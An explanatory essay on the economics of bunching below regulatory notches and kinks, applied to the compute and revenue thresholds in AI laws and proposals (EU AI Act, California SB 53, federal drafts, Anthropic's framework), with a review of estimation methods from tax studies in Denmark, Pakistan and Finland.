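# Bunching below regulatory thresholds: what the economic evidence predicts for AI compute and revenue triggers

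## Notches, kinks and the thresholds in AI law

Bunching is the clustering of firms, people or products just on the favourable side of a regulatory threshold. A standard example comes from France, which places extra duties on firms once they reach 50 employees. French business records contain more firms with 49 employees, and fewer with 50, than expected from the numbers at neighbouring sizes. Some of the firms at 49 would presumably have grown without the threshold. Economists use the size of such clusters to estimate how strongly a rule changes behaviour.

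A *threshold* is the value of a measured quantity, called the *running variable*, at which a legal duty begins. For the French firm, the running variable is its number of employees and the threshold is fifty. How firms respond depends a good deal on whether the threshold is a notch or a kink.

At a *notch*, the total cost or benefit jumps, so even a small step over the threshold makes a large difference. In an invented example, extra duties cost a firm €20,000 a year once it has 50 employees, and each additional employee brings in €3,000 of profit. The fiftieth hire leaves the firm €17,000 worse off, and the firm needs 56 employees to earn more than it did with 49. At a *kink*, only the rate changes, so the total changes gradually. If the law instead charged €400 for each employee from the fiftieth onward, the fiftieth hire would still bring in €2,600. Income tax brackets are kinks because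 the higher rate applies only to income above the bracket's edge. Kinks can also produce bunching, but notches create a much stronger incentive to bunch.

Legislators have now written thresholds of this kind for artificial intelligence, using two running variables. The first is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as many. Compute is a rough proxy for capability, and developers can estimate it before training starts. The second is revenue, which legislators use mainly to spare small firms.

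### The lines as of December 2026

The European Union's AI Act (2024), the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are all law. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) groups the three state laws as laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released with four colleagues on 4 June 2026. Its tiers below come from the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The last row is a proposal by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in June 2026 as its *Advanced AI Framework*.

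| Rule and tier | Compute condition | Revenue or spending condition | How they combine | Main duties that begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Compute alone | Notify the European Commission; test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model |
| California SB 53, "frontier developer" | More than 10^26 operations | None | Compute alone | Basic transparency report; incident reports; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection |
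| California SB 53, "large frontier developer" | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million gross revenue, affiliates included, in the preceding calendar year | Both | Published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; regular reports to the state on internal use |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | An annual revenue line, for the heavier duties only | Compute alone for lighter duties, both for heavier ones | Two tiers, as in California |
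| Great American AI Act draft, "frontier developer" | Has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model" | More than $50 million gross revenue, affiliates included, in the prior calendar year | Both | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Great American AI Act draft, "large frontier developer" | As above | More than $500 million, on the same basis | Both | Published safety framework; independent audits at least twice a year |
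| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million a year of AI-derived revenue (adjusted for inflation), or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development | Compute plus either money test | Safety framework; risk report every six months; system cards; independent evaluation; security programme |

Every row describes a notch. A developer that trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations owes California the same kinds of report as one that uses ten times as many, while a developer that stops slightly below that number owes none of them. The same holds at $500 million of revenue. Fines can scale with size, as Anthropic proposes, but developers pay them for violations, not for crossing a threshold.

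The EU's compute threshold only partly determines which rules apply to a model. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model lacks the capabilities the Act is aimed at, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its market reach. Providers of smaller general-purpose models already have documentation and copyright duties, and crossing the threshold adds to these. A developer that stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP would probably avoid the additional duties.

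SB 53 has two steps. The lower one depends on compute alone and requires little. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a frontier developer must publish a report with seven items: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A model card, the document that commonly describes a model at release, meets this requirement if it includes these items. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

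The higher step adds the revenue condition and many more duties. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of the trained model). It must review the framework every year and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models.

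The heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue conditions, so crossing 10^26 adds more duties for some developers than for others. A company with billions of dollars in revenue takes on both sets of duties with its first frontier model, while a start-up with $40 million takes on only the shorter set unless its revenue later passes $500 million. Under SB 53, high-revenue companies should therefore have more reason than low-revenue ones to bunch below the compute threshold. Only developers that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model have a reason to stay below the revenue threshold.

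The definitions also determine how easily a developer could stay below the threshold. California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so splitting one run into stages does not help. The California definition does not mention computation used to generate synthetic training data, but a recital of the EU Act includes it, so the same model could have a lower total in California than in the EU. A developer is covered in California once it begins a run that it intends to take past the threshold, which means that one hoping to avoid coverage has to plan a smaller run from the start. However, the transparency report is due only for frontier models, so a company that already has one very large model can still avoid another report by keeping its next model below the threshold.

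SB 53's revenue test counts gross revenue from every line of business and from all companies under common control, so a laboratory with no sales of its own is "large" if its parent's revenue is above the threshold. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer with $510 million in revenue in 2026 is large throughout 2027, and stops being large in 2028 if its 2027 revenue falls below the threshold. By contrast, a developer that has trained a frontier model cannot later drop back below the compute threshold.

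These thresholds changed for political reasons before any developer had to respond to them. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed SB 53 during its passage to meet opponents' concerns, raising the revenue threshold for large developers and dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The federal discussion draft includes an audit requirement. As ArentFox Schiff describe it, a large developer would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, with access to its unredacted records and systems, to assess both its compliance and the adequacy of its framework. The increase in obligations at $500 million would therefore be larger than in California. The draft also sets a revenue minimum of $50 million for even its light duties, so no developer would come within its scope on compute alone.

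### The dispute over 10^25

The sharpest public objection to Anthropic's choice of the lower compute line has come from David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Sacks wrote in a post that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He raised the point again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that day with five principles for AI legislation (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

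Sacks argues that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP could favour established companies over their smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He says the leading models now take roughly 10^27 FLOP to train, so the threshold is about a hundred times below the frontier and covers less capable systems. He also argues that compliance costs are largely fixed, so a well-funded laboratory can absorb them more easily than a small firm or an independent developer.

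The arithmetic in the first part of Sacks's objection is right, but it also counts against a threshold of 10^26, since the frontier is already ten times past that. The part about small developers is weaker against what Anthropic proposed in June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the framework, confines the rules to models above 10^25 FLOP from companies that earn more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up below both financial thresholds is exempt, however much compute it uses. Anthropic published this condition months before Sacks objected, and it is the closest that supporters of the lower compute threshold have come to a reply. In October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded to four complaints from critics of the draft bill, none of them about the compute threshold.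 He described the bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Sacks's complaint depends largely on the word "eventually". Compute gets cheaper, and successful start-ups grow. A young company with large investors could spend $1 billion a year on research well before it had much revenue, and Anthropic's test would cover it. It is doubtful that such a company is a small developer. The objection is stronger against the European Union's rule, where the 10^25 compute threshold applies regardless of a provider's revenue.

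The dispute over small firms reflects a disagreement about the threshold's purpose. Sacks wants it to rise with the frontier. Anthropic ties it to "our current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", and adds that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, in which case a test of capabilities might work better than a count of operations. On that view, a model does not become safe because a rival has since trained a bigger one. In the preamble to SB 53, California's legislators wrote of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but they also acknowledged that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require a further law.

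The level of the compute threshold determines which running variable matters for bunching. A company with $500 million of AI revenue that trains its own general-purpose models has very likely passed 10^25 already, or could stay below it only by giving up on competitive models. Most of the incentive to bunch under Anthropic's proposal would therefore be at the two monetary thresholds. One is based on "AI-derived" revenue, which a company with many products has some freedom to allocate. A compute threshold of 10^26 leaves a wider range of useful models below it, so a developer might plausibly limit compute to avoid crossing it.

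### Changes under discussion

California may rewrite its law before anyone has had long to study the current one. On 18 November 2026 the state released recommendations from a group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists baseline standards set by the state, independent testing through all stages of training and deployment, wider incident reporting, authority to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors. The list gives no new compute or revenue figure. Under the recommendations, "all AI companies" must follow the baseline standards. Taken literally, that would remove the notch for those duties, because a developer could not escape them by staying small. But the announcement also refers to independent oversight of "powerful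 AI models", and the legislature would have to define "powerful" if it adopted such a rule. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

Congress has several AI bills but has not passed any. Obernolte and colleagues turned part of the June discussion draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Its requirements vary with the size of the developer. Trahan published a revised version in November, and two further proposals followed, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes all three as setting up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block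 dangerous models. MONITOR would go furthest by requiring developers of advanced models to get approval before release. Wherever Congress set the threshold, such a licence would burden a developer far more than a seven-item report, giving it a much stronger reason to stay below.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. If one passed, developers could face a federal threshold in addition to the state thresholds at 10^26 and the European one at 10^25. A company that sells in Europe reaches the lower European threshold first. Crossing the American thresholds may then cost it less, because it already has staff and procedures for compliance.

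A developer that stops below a compute threshold also usually ends up with a weaker product, because it trains its model with less compute. Detecting that it had stopped would be harder than in the French case. French records cover large numbers of firms of every size, whereas Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, described its targets as "the handful of companies" at the advanced end, in remarks quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The transparency report that SB 53 requires does not include the amount of compute used, and a developer that stays under 10^26 does not have to file the report. European officials can request that figure from many providers below their threshold, but they do not have to publish it.

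## How a notch changes choices and how the response is measured

In the simplest model of a notch, a firm pays a fixed cost F at any size above the threshold T, but not at or below T. The rule doesn't affect a firm that would choose a size below T anyway. A firm that would otherwise choose a larger size stops at T if the profit it gives up by staying there is less than F.

The two amounts are equal for the *marginal buncher*, the firm that is indifferent between stopping at T and crossing to its preferred size. Firms stop at T if their preferred size is between T and the marginal buncher's preferred size, and firms that prefer to be larger pay F and grow. Economists therefore measure the strength of a notch by how far the marginal buncher's preferred size is above T.

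### A worked model

Suppose a firm uses an amount C of whatever the rule counts and pays a price p for each unit. The value it gets is A√C, where A is higher for firms with better uses for the input. The square root builds in diminishing returns, since a firm has to quadruple C to double its value. Before any compliance cost, profit is

A√C − pC.

Profit is highest when one more unit adds as much value as it costs, so A/(2√C) = p. The firm therefore prefers the size C* = (A/2p)². At that size, the value is twice the spending, so the profit equals the spending, pC*.

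A firm that stops at T instead earns A√T − pT, which is the same as 2p√(C*T) − pT. Subtracting this from pC* gives the profit lost by stopping:

p(√C* − √T)² = S(√r − 1)².

Here S = pT is what the firm spends at the threshold, and r = C*/T is its preferred size divided by the threshold. The firm stops if this loss is less than F. For the marginal buncher the loss equals F, so

r = (1 + √(F/S))².

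If S = 100 and F = 1, both measured over the same period, the marginal buncher has r = 1.21. It would earn 121 at its preferred size, before paying F, and 120 at the threshold, so it gains nothing by paying 1 to grow 21%. With F = 5, r is about 1.50, and the marginal buncher gives up a third of its preferred size to save a cost equal to about 3% of its profit.

| Fixed cost as a share of spending at the threshold | Marginal buncher's preferred size, as a multiple of the threshold |
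|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.06 |
| 1% | 1.21 |
| 5% | 1.50 |
| 25% | 2.25 |
| 100% | 4.00 |

Modest costs can thus hold back firms that want to be much larger, because profit changes very little near its peak. A firm expands until the next unit is barely worth its price, so the last units it would have added contribute almost nothing to profit. The loss from staying smaller grows roughly with the square of the distance from the preferred size. Even if lawmakers cut the cost of crossing the threshold from 5 to 1, a firm that wants to be 20% above it would still have a reason to stop there.

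The effect fades for firms with larger plans. A firm that prefers twice the threshold would lose about 17 by stopping at T, so it pays the 5 and crosses. Because F is the same at every size above T, the firm then grows to its preferred size. If all firms faced the same F and S, a chart of firm sizes would show a spike at T, no firms between T and the marginal buncher's preferred size, and an unchanged distribution beyond that.

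These numbers depend on how fast returns diminish. If value rose with C to the power 0.75 instead of 0.5, extra units would stay only slightly profitable over a wider range of C, and a cost of 5 would hold back firms with r up to about 1.75. With a power of 0.25, the limit would be about 1.39.

### From a chart of sizes to a response

To measure bunching, an economist has to estimate the *counterfactual distribution*, which is how many firms would have been at each size without the threshold. Three papers developed the usual method. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, used American tax returns to estimate responsiveness from bunching at kinks. Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011), in *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*, fitted a flexible curve to Danish incomes. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization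 Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, extended the method to notches. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, reviews the method's later spread to social insurance, education, regulation and private-sector prices as more administrative records became available.

Economists sort firms into narrow bins by size and count the firms in each. They then fit a polynomial (a smooth curve) to the counts, leaving out a window around the threshold that contains all the bins the threshold has affected. Inside the window, the curve estimates the counterfactual, which is the number of firms each bin would hold without the threshold. The *excess mass* is the surplus of firms relative to the curve just below the threshold, and the *missing mass* is the shortfall above the threshold.

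The lower edge of the window is usually easy to pick by eye, because the pile below a notch tends to be sharp. The upper edge is harder, because the shortfall fades out gradually. Every firm in the pile came from above the threshold, so the excess mass should equal the missing mass, and Kleven and Waseem use this to find the upper edge. They start with an upper edge close to the threshold, which gives too little missing mass, then move it up and refit the curve until the two match.

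Here is an example with invented counts, for a rule that applies to firms larger than 100.

| Size of firm | Firms observed | Firms on the fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61–70 | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| 71–80 | 230 | 230 | 0 |
| 81–90 | 220 | 220 | 0 |
| 91–100 | 490 | 210 | +280 |
| 101–110 | 80 | 200 | −120 |
| 111–120 | 100 | 190 | −90 |
| 121–130 | 130 | 180 | −50 |
| 131–140 | 150 | 170 | −20 |
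| 141–150 | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| 151–160 | 150 | 150 | 0 |

The window runs from 91 to 140, and in this example a straight line fits the bins outside it. The excess mass is 280 firms, and the missing mass is 120 + 90 + 50 + 20, also 280. Dividing the excess by 200, the number of firms the line predicts for a bin just above the threshold, gives a response of 1.4 bins, or 14 units of size. The excess therefore equals the number of firms that would otherwise have had sizes between 100 and about 114.

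If all firms were alike and free to adjust, the marginal buncher's preferred size would be 114. But 80 firms remain in the bin just above the threshold, and the shortfall continues up to 140, so some firms must be responding much more than others. The figure of 14 is therefore an average that includes firms that did not respond at all. The most responsive firms seem to have come down from about 140.

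The implied cost depends heavily on which of these figures is used. In the worked model, r = 1.14 corresponds to a fixed cost of about 0.5% of spending at the threshold, and r = 1.40 to about 3.4%. A difference of less than a quarter in preferred size changes the cost by a factor of about seven because the model squares the distance from the threshold.

Such an estimate often has no sampling error, because economists have the records of every taxpayer or firm. They calculate standard errors by reshuffling the gaps between the counts and the curve, refitting the curve many times and measuring how much the estimate changes. As Chetty and colleagues point out, these standard errors measure how badly the curve might fit. Economists disagree about how far to trust a smooth curve inside the window, where they have no undisturbed data to check it against.

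### Small responses at kinks

Saez studied kinks in the American income tax, the bracket cutoffs where the marginal rate rises. People who would have earned a little more than the cutoff keep less of each extra dollar above it, so some of them earn only up to the cutoff. Saez had shown in theory that the number who bunch there is proportional to the *elasticity* of income, the percentage by which income changes when the share of an extra dollar that a person keeps changes by 1%. To estimate this number, Saez treated the income distribution just above the kink as a trapezoid. Hsu (2020) explains this step in *Bunching*. People who cannot or will not adjust their income have an elasticity of zero and would not bunch at a kink.

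Saez found bunching at only two kinks in the tax schedule. One was the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, where the bunching was clear but only among the self-employed. The other was the point where income first becomes taxable. A simple model of tax evasion could explain the bunching at the credit, since the self-employed report their own income and can reach the kink without changing how much they work. Economists call this a *reporting response*, as opposed to a *real response*, in which people change what they do.

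Denmark had a much larger kink at the cutoff for its top tax bracket, where the share of an extra krone that a worker kept fell by about 30%. Chetty and colleagues studied it using 17.9 million yearly observations of wage earners from 1994 to 2001. They grouped incomes into bins of 1,000 kroner and fitted a seventh-degree polynomial to the counts, leaving out bins within 7,500 kroner of the cutoff. A kink creates no gap above the cutoff to offset the excess of people near it, so they raised the fitted curve to the right of the cutoff until it covered the same number of people as the actual distribution.

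The excess mass was 81% of the height of the curve around the cutoff. Since the bins were about 1,000 kroner wide, the marginal buncher had given up about 810 kroner of income, or about 0.3% of the 2000 cutoff of 267,600 kroner. All the elasticities that Chetty and colleagues observed among wage earners were below 0.02.

Chetty and colleagues think the elasticity would probably be about ten times what they observed if workers faced no obstacles to changing their hours. Most Danish employees cannot choose their exact hours, and a job that puts them at the cutoff takes effort to find. Self-employed Danes, who can set their own hours, bunched sharply at both large and small kinks. Wage earners bunched very little at a kink a third as large as the top one, as one would expect if people search for a different job only when enough money is at stake.

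A *friction* is anything that keeps people or firms from adjusting when they would benefit from it, such as inattention, contracts, or inputs that come only in large units. When the pile at a kink is small, researchers can't tell from the pile alone whether people are unresponsive or would respond strongly if frictions didn't stop them.

### Pakistan's notches and the range nobody should choose

Kleven and Waseem separated them using a feature that notches have and kinks lack. They studied Pakistan's income tax, which at the time applied each bracket's rate to a person's whole income, so that one extra rupee could raise the tax on all of it. The rate for the self-employed rose from 0% to 25% over thirteen notches. The tax authority gave them every personal return filed for 2006 to 2009, about four million. The study is a chapter of Waseem's *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment*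 (2013).

At an income of 500,000 rupees, then worth roughly $6,000 to $8,000, the tax rate on all of a self-employed person's income rose from 10% to 12.5%. Someone who earned exactly 500,000 kept 450,000. Earning one more rupee added 12,500 to the tax bill, and the person had to earn 514,286 to keep 450,000 again. Kleven and Waseem call the range between those two incomes "strictly dominated" because anyone in it could have worked less and taken home more. Nobody who understood the tax schedule and could adjust their income should be in that range, whatever value they place on money and leisure.

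Many people were in the dominated range anyway, and their number gives a direct measure of friction. At the 500,000 notch, the range contained 51% as many people as the fitted curve predicted. If 51% of the people there were stuck, it is reasonable to assume that about 51% of those slightly further up were too, and that the observed bunching includes only the other 49%. Dividing that bunching by 0.49 estimates what it would have been without frictions.

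The same correction applies to the invented counts above. Suppose an economist knew that no firm should choose a size from 101 to 110. That bin has 80 firms instead of the predicted 200, so 40% are stuck. Dividing the average response of 14 by the 0.6 that are not stuck gives about 23, which raises the implied fixed cost from 0.5% of spending to 1.2%.

The results below are for self-employed men who did not report their income in round thousands.

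| Income at the notch (rupees) | Rise in tax rate (percentage points) | Width of dominated range (rupees) | Share remaining in that range | Estimated response without frictions (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.0 | 2,105 | 53% | 17,000–34,000 |
| 300,000 | 2.5 | 8,108 | 68% | 27,500–36,000 |
| 400,000 | 2.5 | 11,111 | 71% | 29,500–42,000 |
| 500,000 | 2.5 | 14,286 | 51% | 30,500–40,000 |
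| 600,000 | 2.5 | 17,647 | 86% | 31,500–35,500 |

The low and high estimates of each response come from different methods. The low estimate corrects for people who are stuck above the notch. It probably understates the response, because the share who are stuck should rise with distance from the notch. People farther above it gain less by moving down to it, so a smaller obstacle can stop them. The high estimate is the point where the missing mass ends. It reflects the most responsive people, so it overstates the average response.

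Waseem reports that excess mass among the self-employed at the four upper notches ranged from 1.7 to 5.5 times the height of the curve. Among wage earners, whose notches were also smaller, it was only 0.3 to 0.8 times. About 90% of wage earners in the dominated ranges did not respond, and without frictions their bunching would have been about ten times as large. Most people facing these notches therefore gave up money they could have kept, which for the self-employed at the upper notches came to at least 2.5% of their income.

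The underlying elasticities were small even after the correction. At 500,000 rupees the estimates were 0.06 and 0.08, although the response was 6% to 8% of income. The worked model also combines a small elasticity with a large response. Crossing a notch costs so much that even people who are not very sensitive to ordinary tax rates make large changes to avoid it. A large response at a notch therefore does not show that the same people would react strongly to a gradual change.

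Frictions eased a little with time. Among 167,500 self-employed people who filed every year, the share in dominated ranges fell from 2.5% in 2006 to 1.8% in 2009, while the share in the ranges just below notches rose from 35% to 43%. People seldom stayed in a dominated range for more than two or three years. Misunderstanding partly explains why they were there. Some taxpayers reported an amount of tax that did not match their own stated income, and this mismatch was two to three times as common in dominated ranges as just below notches in most years. Four years of records are too few to show whether the frictions would eventually disappear.

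Tax cutoffs fall on round numbers, and people with poor records tend to report round incomes, so some of the bunching at a cutoff would occur without the tax. To account for this, Kleven and Waseem separately analysed the roughly 40% of self-employed filers who did not report income in whole thousands. For the full group, they compared bunching at notches with bunching at equally round numbers where the tax did not change. The estimated frictions were about the same. The problem is general because legislators tend to set thresholds at round numbers.

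An earlier draft, Kleven and Waseem's *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012), adds two checks. In 2008 Pakistan let wage earners choose a tax schedule with kinks, which in effect removed the notches. The piles and gaps around the old cutoffs vanished, and any bunching at the new kinks was too small to be statistically significant. This is good evidence that the notches had caused the piles. The draft also compares the income that wage earners declared with the wages their employers reported, which are harder to falsify. This suggests that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was a real change in earnings rather than misreporting.

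Pakistan also taxed people at a higher rate, by an average of six percentage points, if at least half of their income came from self-employment. The most responsive people cut their self-employment share by 37 percentage points or more, and some went well below the cutoff. Kleven and Waseem could not tell whether these people had changed how they earned their money or only relabelled it.

### Why compliance costs are harder to read

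Pakistan's dominated ranges existed because the jump in tax was the same for everyone with the same income, and because the running variable was money, so an extra rupee of earnings could add at most one rupee, less tax, to take-home income. A flat charge would also have created such a range. If a person who pays 10% tax owed another 10,000 rupees on crossing a cutoff, the range would be 10,000/0.9, or about 11,111 rupees, wide.

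When a duty begins at a given number of employees or units of input, the cost of complying usually differs between firms, and outsiders seldom know it. So a firm with very low compliance costs can reasonably choose to operate just above the threshold.

The value of an extra unit also has no upper limit common to all firms. In the worked model with S = 100 and F = 5, a firm that would prefer twice the threshold recovers the fixed cost once it is about 14% past T, while one that would prefer nine times the threshold recovers it after about 2.5%. These firms would normally keep growing, but a full factory or a limited budget might hold one of them slightly above T, and crossing would still have been the right choice. At any distance above the threshold, a firm could value the extra units enough to make that size worthwhile.

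A firm just above a compliance threshold may therefore have made a mistake, or it may have low costs or an unusually profitable use for a few more units. An economist who treats every such firm as unable to adjust will overcorrect and overestimate the response, while one who makes no correction will probably underestimate it. Without a range that no firm would deliberately choose, economists cannot tell from the counts which error is worse.

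Revenue thresholds are a partial exception. An extra euro of sales adds at most a euro of profit, so a firm whose sales exceed the threshold by less than its compliance cost would do better to turn the last customers away. This range is very narrow, at 0.2% of revenue for a compliance cost of €20,000 and a threshold of €10 million. Refusing customers may also lose the firm future sales, which narrows the range further.

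Economists can also estimate a compliance cost by comparing bunching before and after a rule changes. Alosa (2025), in *Bunching Techniques to Identify Threshold Effects*, describes a study by Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen of small Finnish businesses, which had to register for value-added tax once their sales passed €8,500. Before 2004 the tax bill jumped at the threshold. A relief scheme then turned that jump into a kink, and a reform in 2010 made filing easier. The economists used the amount of bunching in each of the three periods to estimate three unknowns: the elasticity of revenue, the cost of filing before 2010, and the cost of filing after it.

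Filing costs explained most of the bunching. When Harju and colleagues allowed for a cost of about €1,300, the estimated elasticity fell from 0.55 to 0.016. Attributing all the bunching to the tax would have made these businesses seem over thirty times as sensitive to it as they were. Paperwork alone can therefore keep firms small, though €1,300 is a heavy burden for a business with sales of €8,500.

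Newer estimators account for frictions explicitly. In *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) note that the frictionless model predicts an exact spike and an empty dominated range, but in real data the spike is spread out and the dominated range contains people. Their method describes the spread with a single "lumpiness" parameter, so economists don't have to choose the edges of a window. In simulations in the 2024 version, Anagol and colleagues found that conventional methods may underestimate elasticities and overstate the precision of the estimates.

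### Firms that never reach the threshold

In the worked model, each firm chooses its size once, but real firms grow over years. A firm that delays crossing the threshold this year starts the next year smaller than it would have been, and may never catch up. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, show how these delays accumulate.

In a simple model, firms are either small or large. Each year a fraction q of the small firms become large and a fraction h of the large ones become small, so in the long run the share of large firms settles at q/(q + h). If a threshold deters a fraction p of the small firms that would have grown, the share settles at (1 − p)q/((1 − p)q + h). If q and h are both 10% and the threshold deters one in five of those firms, the share of large firms falls from 50% to about 44%. The loss includes firms that would have ended up far above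 the threshold, because they too would have had to cross it.

Jysmä and colleagues studied a payroll tax that Finland levied from 1973 to 2009. Firms that claimed more than €50,500 a year in capital depreciation paid a rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than firms below that threshold. While the notch was in force, about 18% fewer firms were above the threshold than would otherwise have been. The shortfall extended to firms claiming more than eight times the threshold amount. Jysmä and colleagues calculated how firms would have been distributed without the notch, using only records from before the tax was abolished, and the result closely matched the distribution that emerged afterwards. The notch also lowered employment, capital and value added by about 10% in the firms subject to it.

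Most of this loss was too far from the threshold for a standard bunching estimate to detect. Economists make this estimate by fitting a curve through the bins above the window, assuming that the threshold has not affected them. If the threshold has kept firms out of those bins for decades, the curve is too low there, and the estimate misses many of the firms that never grew.

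## What a bunching estimate can and cannot identify

To estimate firms' response to a threshold from bunching, an economist has to know how many firms would have been near the threshold without it. A fitted curve can get this number wrong when the threshold has distorted the data outside the window, as the Finnish payroll tax case showed. Several econometricians raise the more basic objection that the estimate depends on the counterfactual distribution inside the window, which nobody can observe, even if the data outside are sound.

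Suppose 200 firms are exactly at a kink. If 100 firms would otherwise have been at each size just above it, the 200 came from the next two sizes, but if only 20 would have been at each size, they came from the next ten. The same amount of bunching is therefore consistent with a small response or one five times as large. Counting the firms that remain above the kink does not show which is correct, because they also face the higher rate and shrink a little, filling the sizes that the bunching firms left.

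Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, proved this for the standard model of how people choose their earnings. For any elasticity above zero, some smooth distribution of preferences would produce exactly the incomes observed, including those away from the kink. In their illustration, the tax rate rises from 0% to 16%, and elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 can all produce the same distribution of incomes. An elasticity of 0.2 would bring people to the kink from up to 3.5% above it, and one of 0.8 from up to 15%. The lower elasticity therefore requires many more people who would otherwise earn just above the kink. Bunching at the kink does show that the elasticity is above zero, as long as preferences vary smoothly, because people who ignored the tax would have no reason to gather there.

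Saez and Kleven have defended the usual method by arguing that any smooth curve is almost straight over a short distance, so a small kink leaves little room for error. Blomquist and colleagues reply that this is circular, because the distance depends on the elasticity the economist is trying to estimate. They also object to polynomials, because a good fit outside the window is no evidence about the shape inside it. The defence still has some force, because an economist who is confident that the elasticity is below 1 can calculate the longest possible distance, about 19% in this example, and consider how much the distribution could plausibly bend over it.

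Blomquist and colleagues tested how much the assumption matters in practice by returning to a kink that Saez had studied, the point at which American married couples' income first became taxable in the 1960s. They calculated bounds on the elasticity by assuming only that the density in the hidden part of the preference distribution stays between its values at the two edges of the window.

| Window around the kink | Estimate with Saez's straight line | Estimate with Chetty and colleagues' polynomial | Lower bound | Upper bound |
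|---|---|---|---|---|
| ± $1,000 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| ± $2,000 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.39 |
| ± $3,000 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.91 |
| ± $4,000 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0 | 1.52 |

Visual inspection in the paper suggested that the kink might still affect incomes more than $2,000 away, but not those more than $4,000 away. With the widest window, the elasticity could be anything from 0 to about 1.5. That range includes all the recent estimates from other methods, which the paper puts between 0.2 and 1.0. Even the straight-line estimate more than quadruples between the narrowest window and the widest.

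### Narrowing the range at a kink

In *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2017) agree that a kink alone cannot identify the response, and they offer three methods that rely on weaker assumptions than the usual ones.

One option is to limit how steeply the hidden distribution can rise or fall. Economists can see its height on each side of the kink, so limiting the slope also limits how high or low it can be in between. The number of people at the kink then gives the shortest and longest distances they could have moved. Bertanha and colleagues suggest starting with the steepest slope visible elsewhere in the data, then trying limits up to twice as steep. If the limit is loose enough for the hidden distribution to fall to zero, the elasticity has no upper bound.

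Another approach is to use information about people, such as their age or whether they file jointly. For a person at the kink, an economist knows only that their preferred income falls within a range. Statisticians call such data censored, and a standard way to analyze them is Tobit regression. It uses people away from the kink to predict where those at the kink would have been, assuming that the same characteristics predict income in both groups. The usual Tobit also assumes that the remaining variation follows a bell curve. Bertanha and colleagues show that the estimate can still be right when that assumption is false, under conditions that include a close match between the fitted and observed distributions of income. Using only data near the kink generally improves the match.

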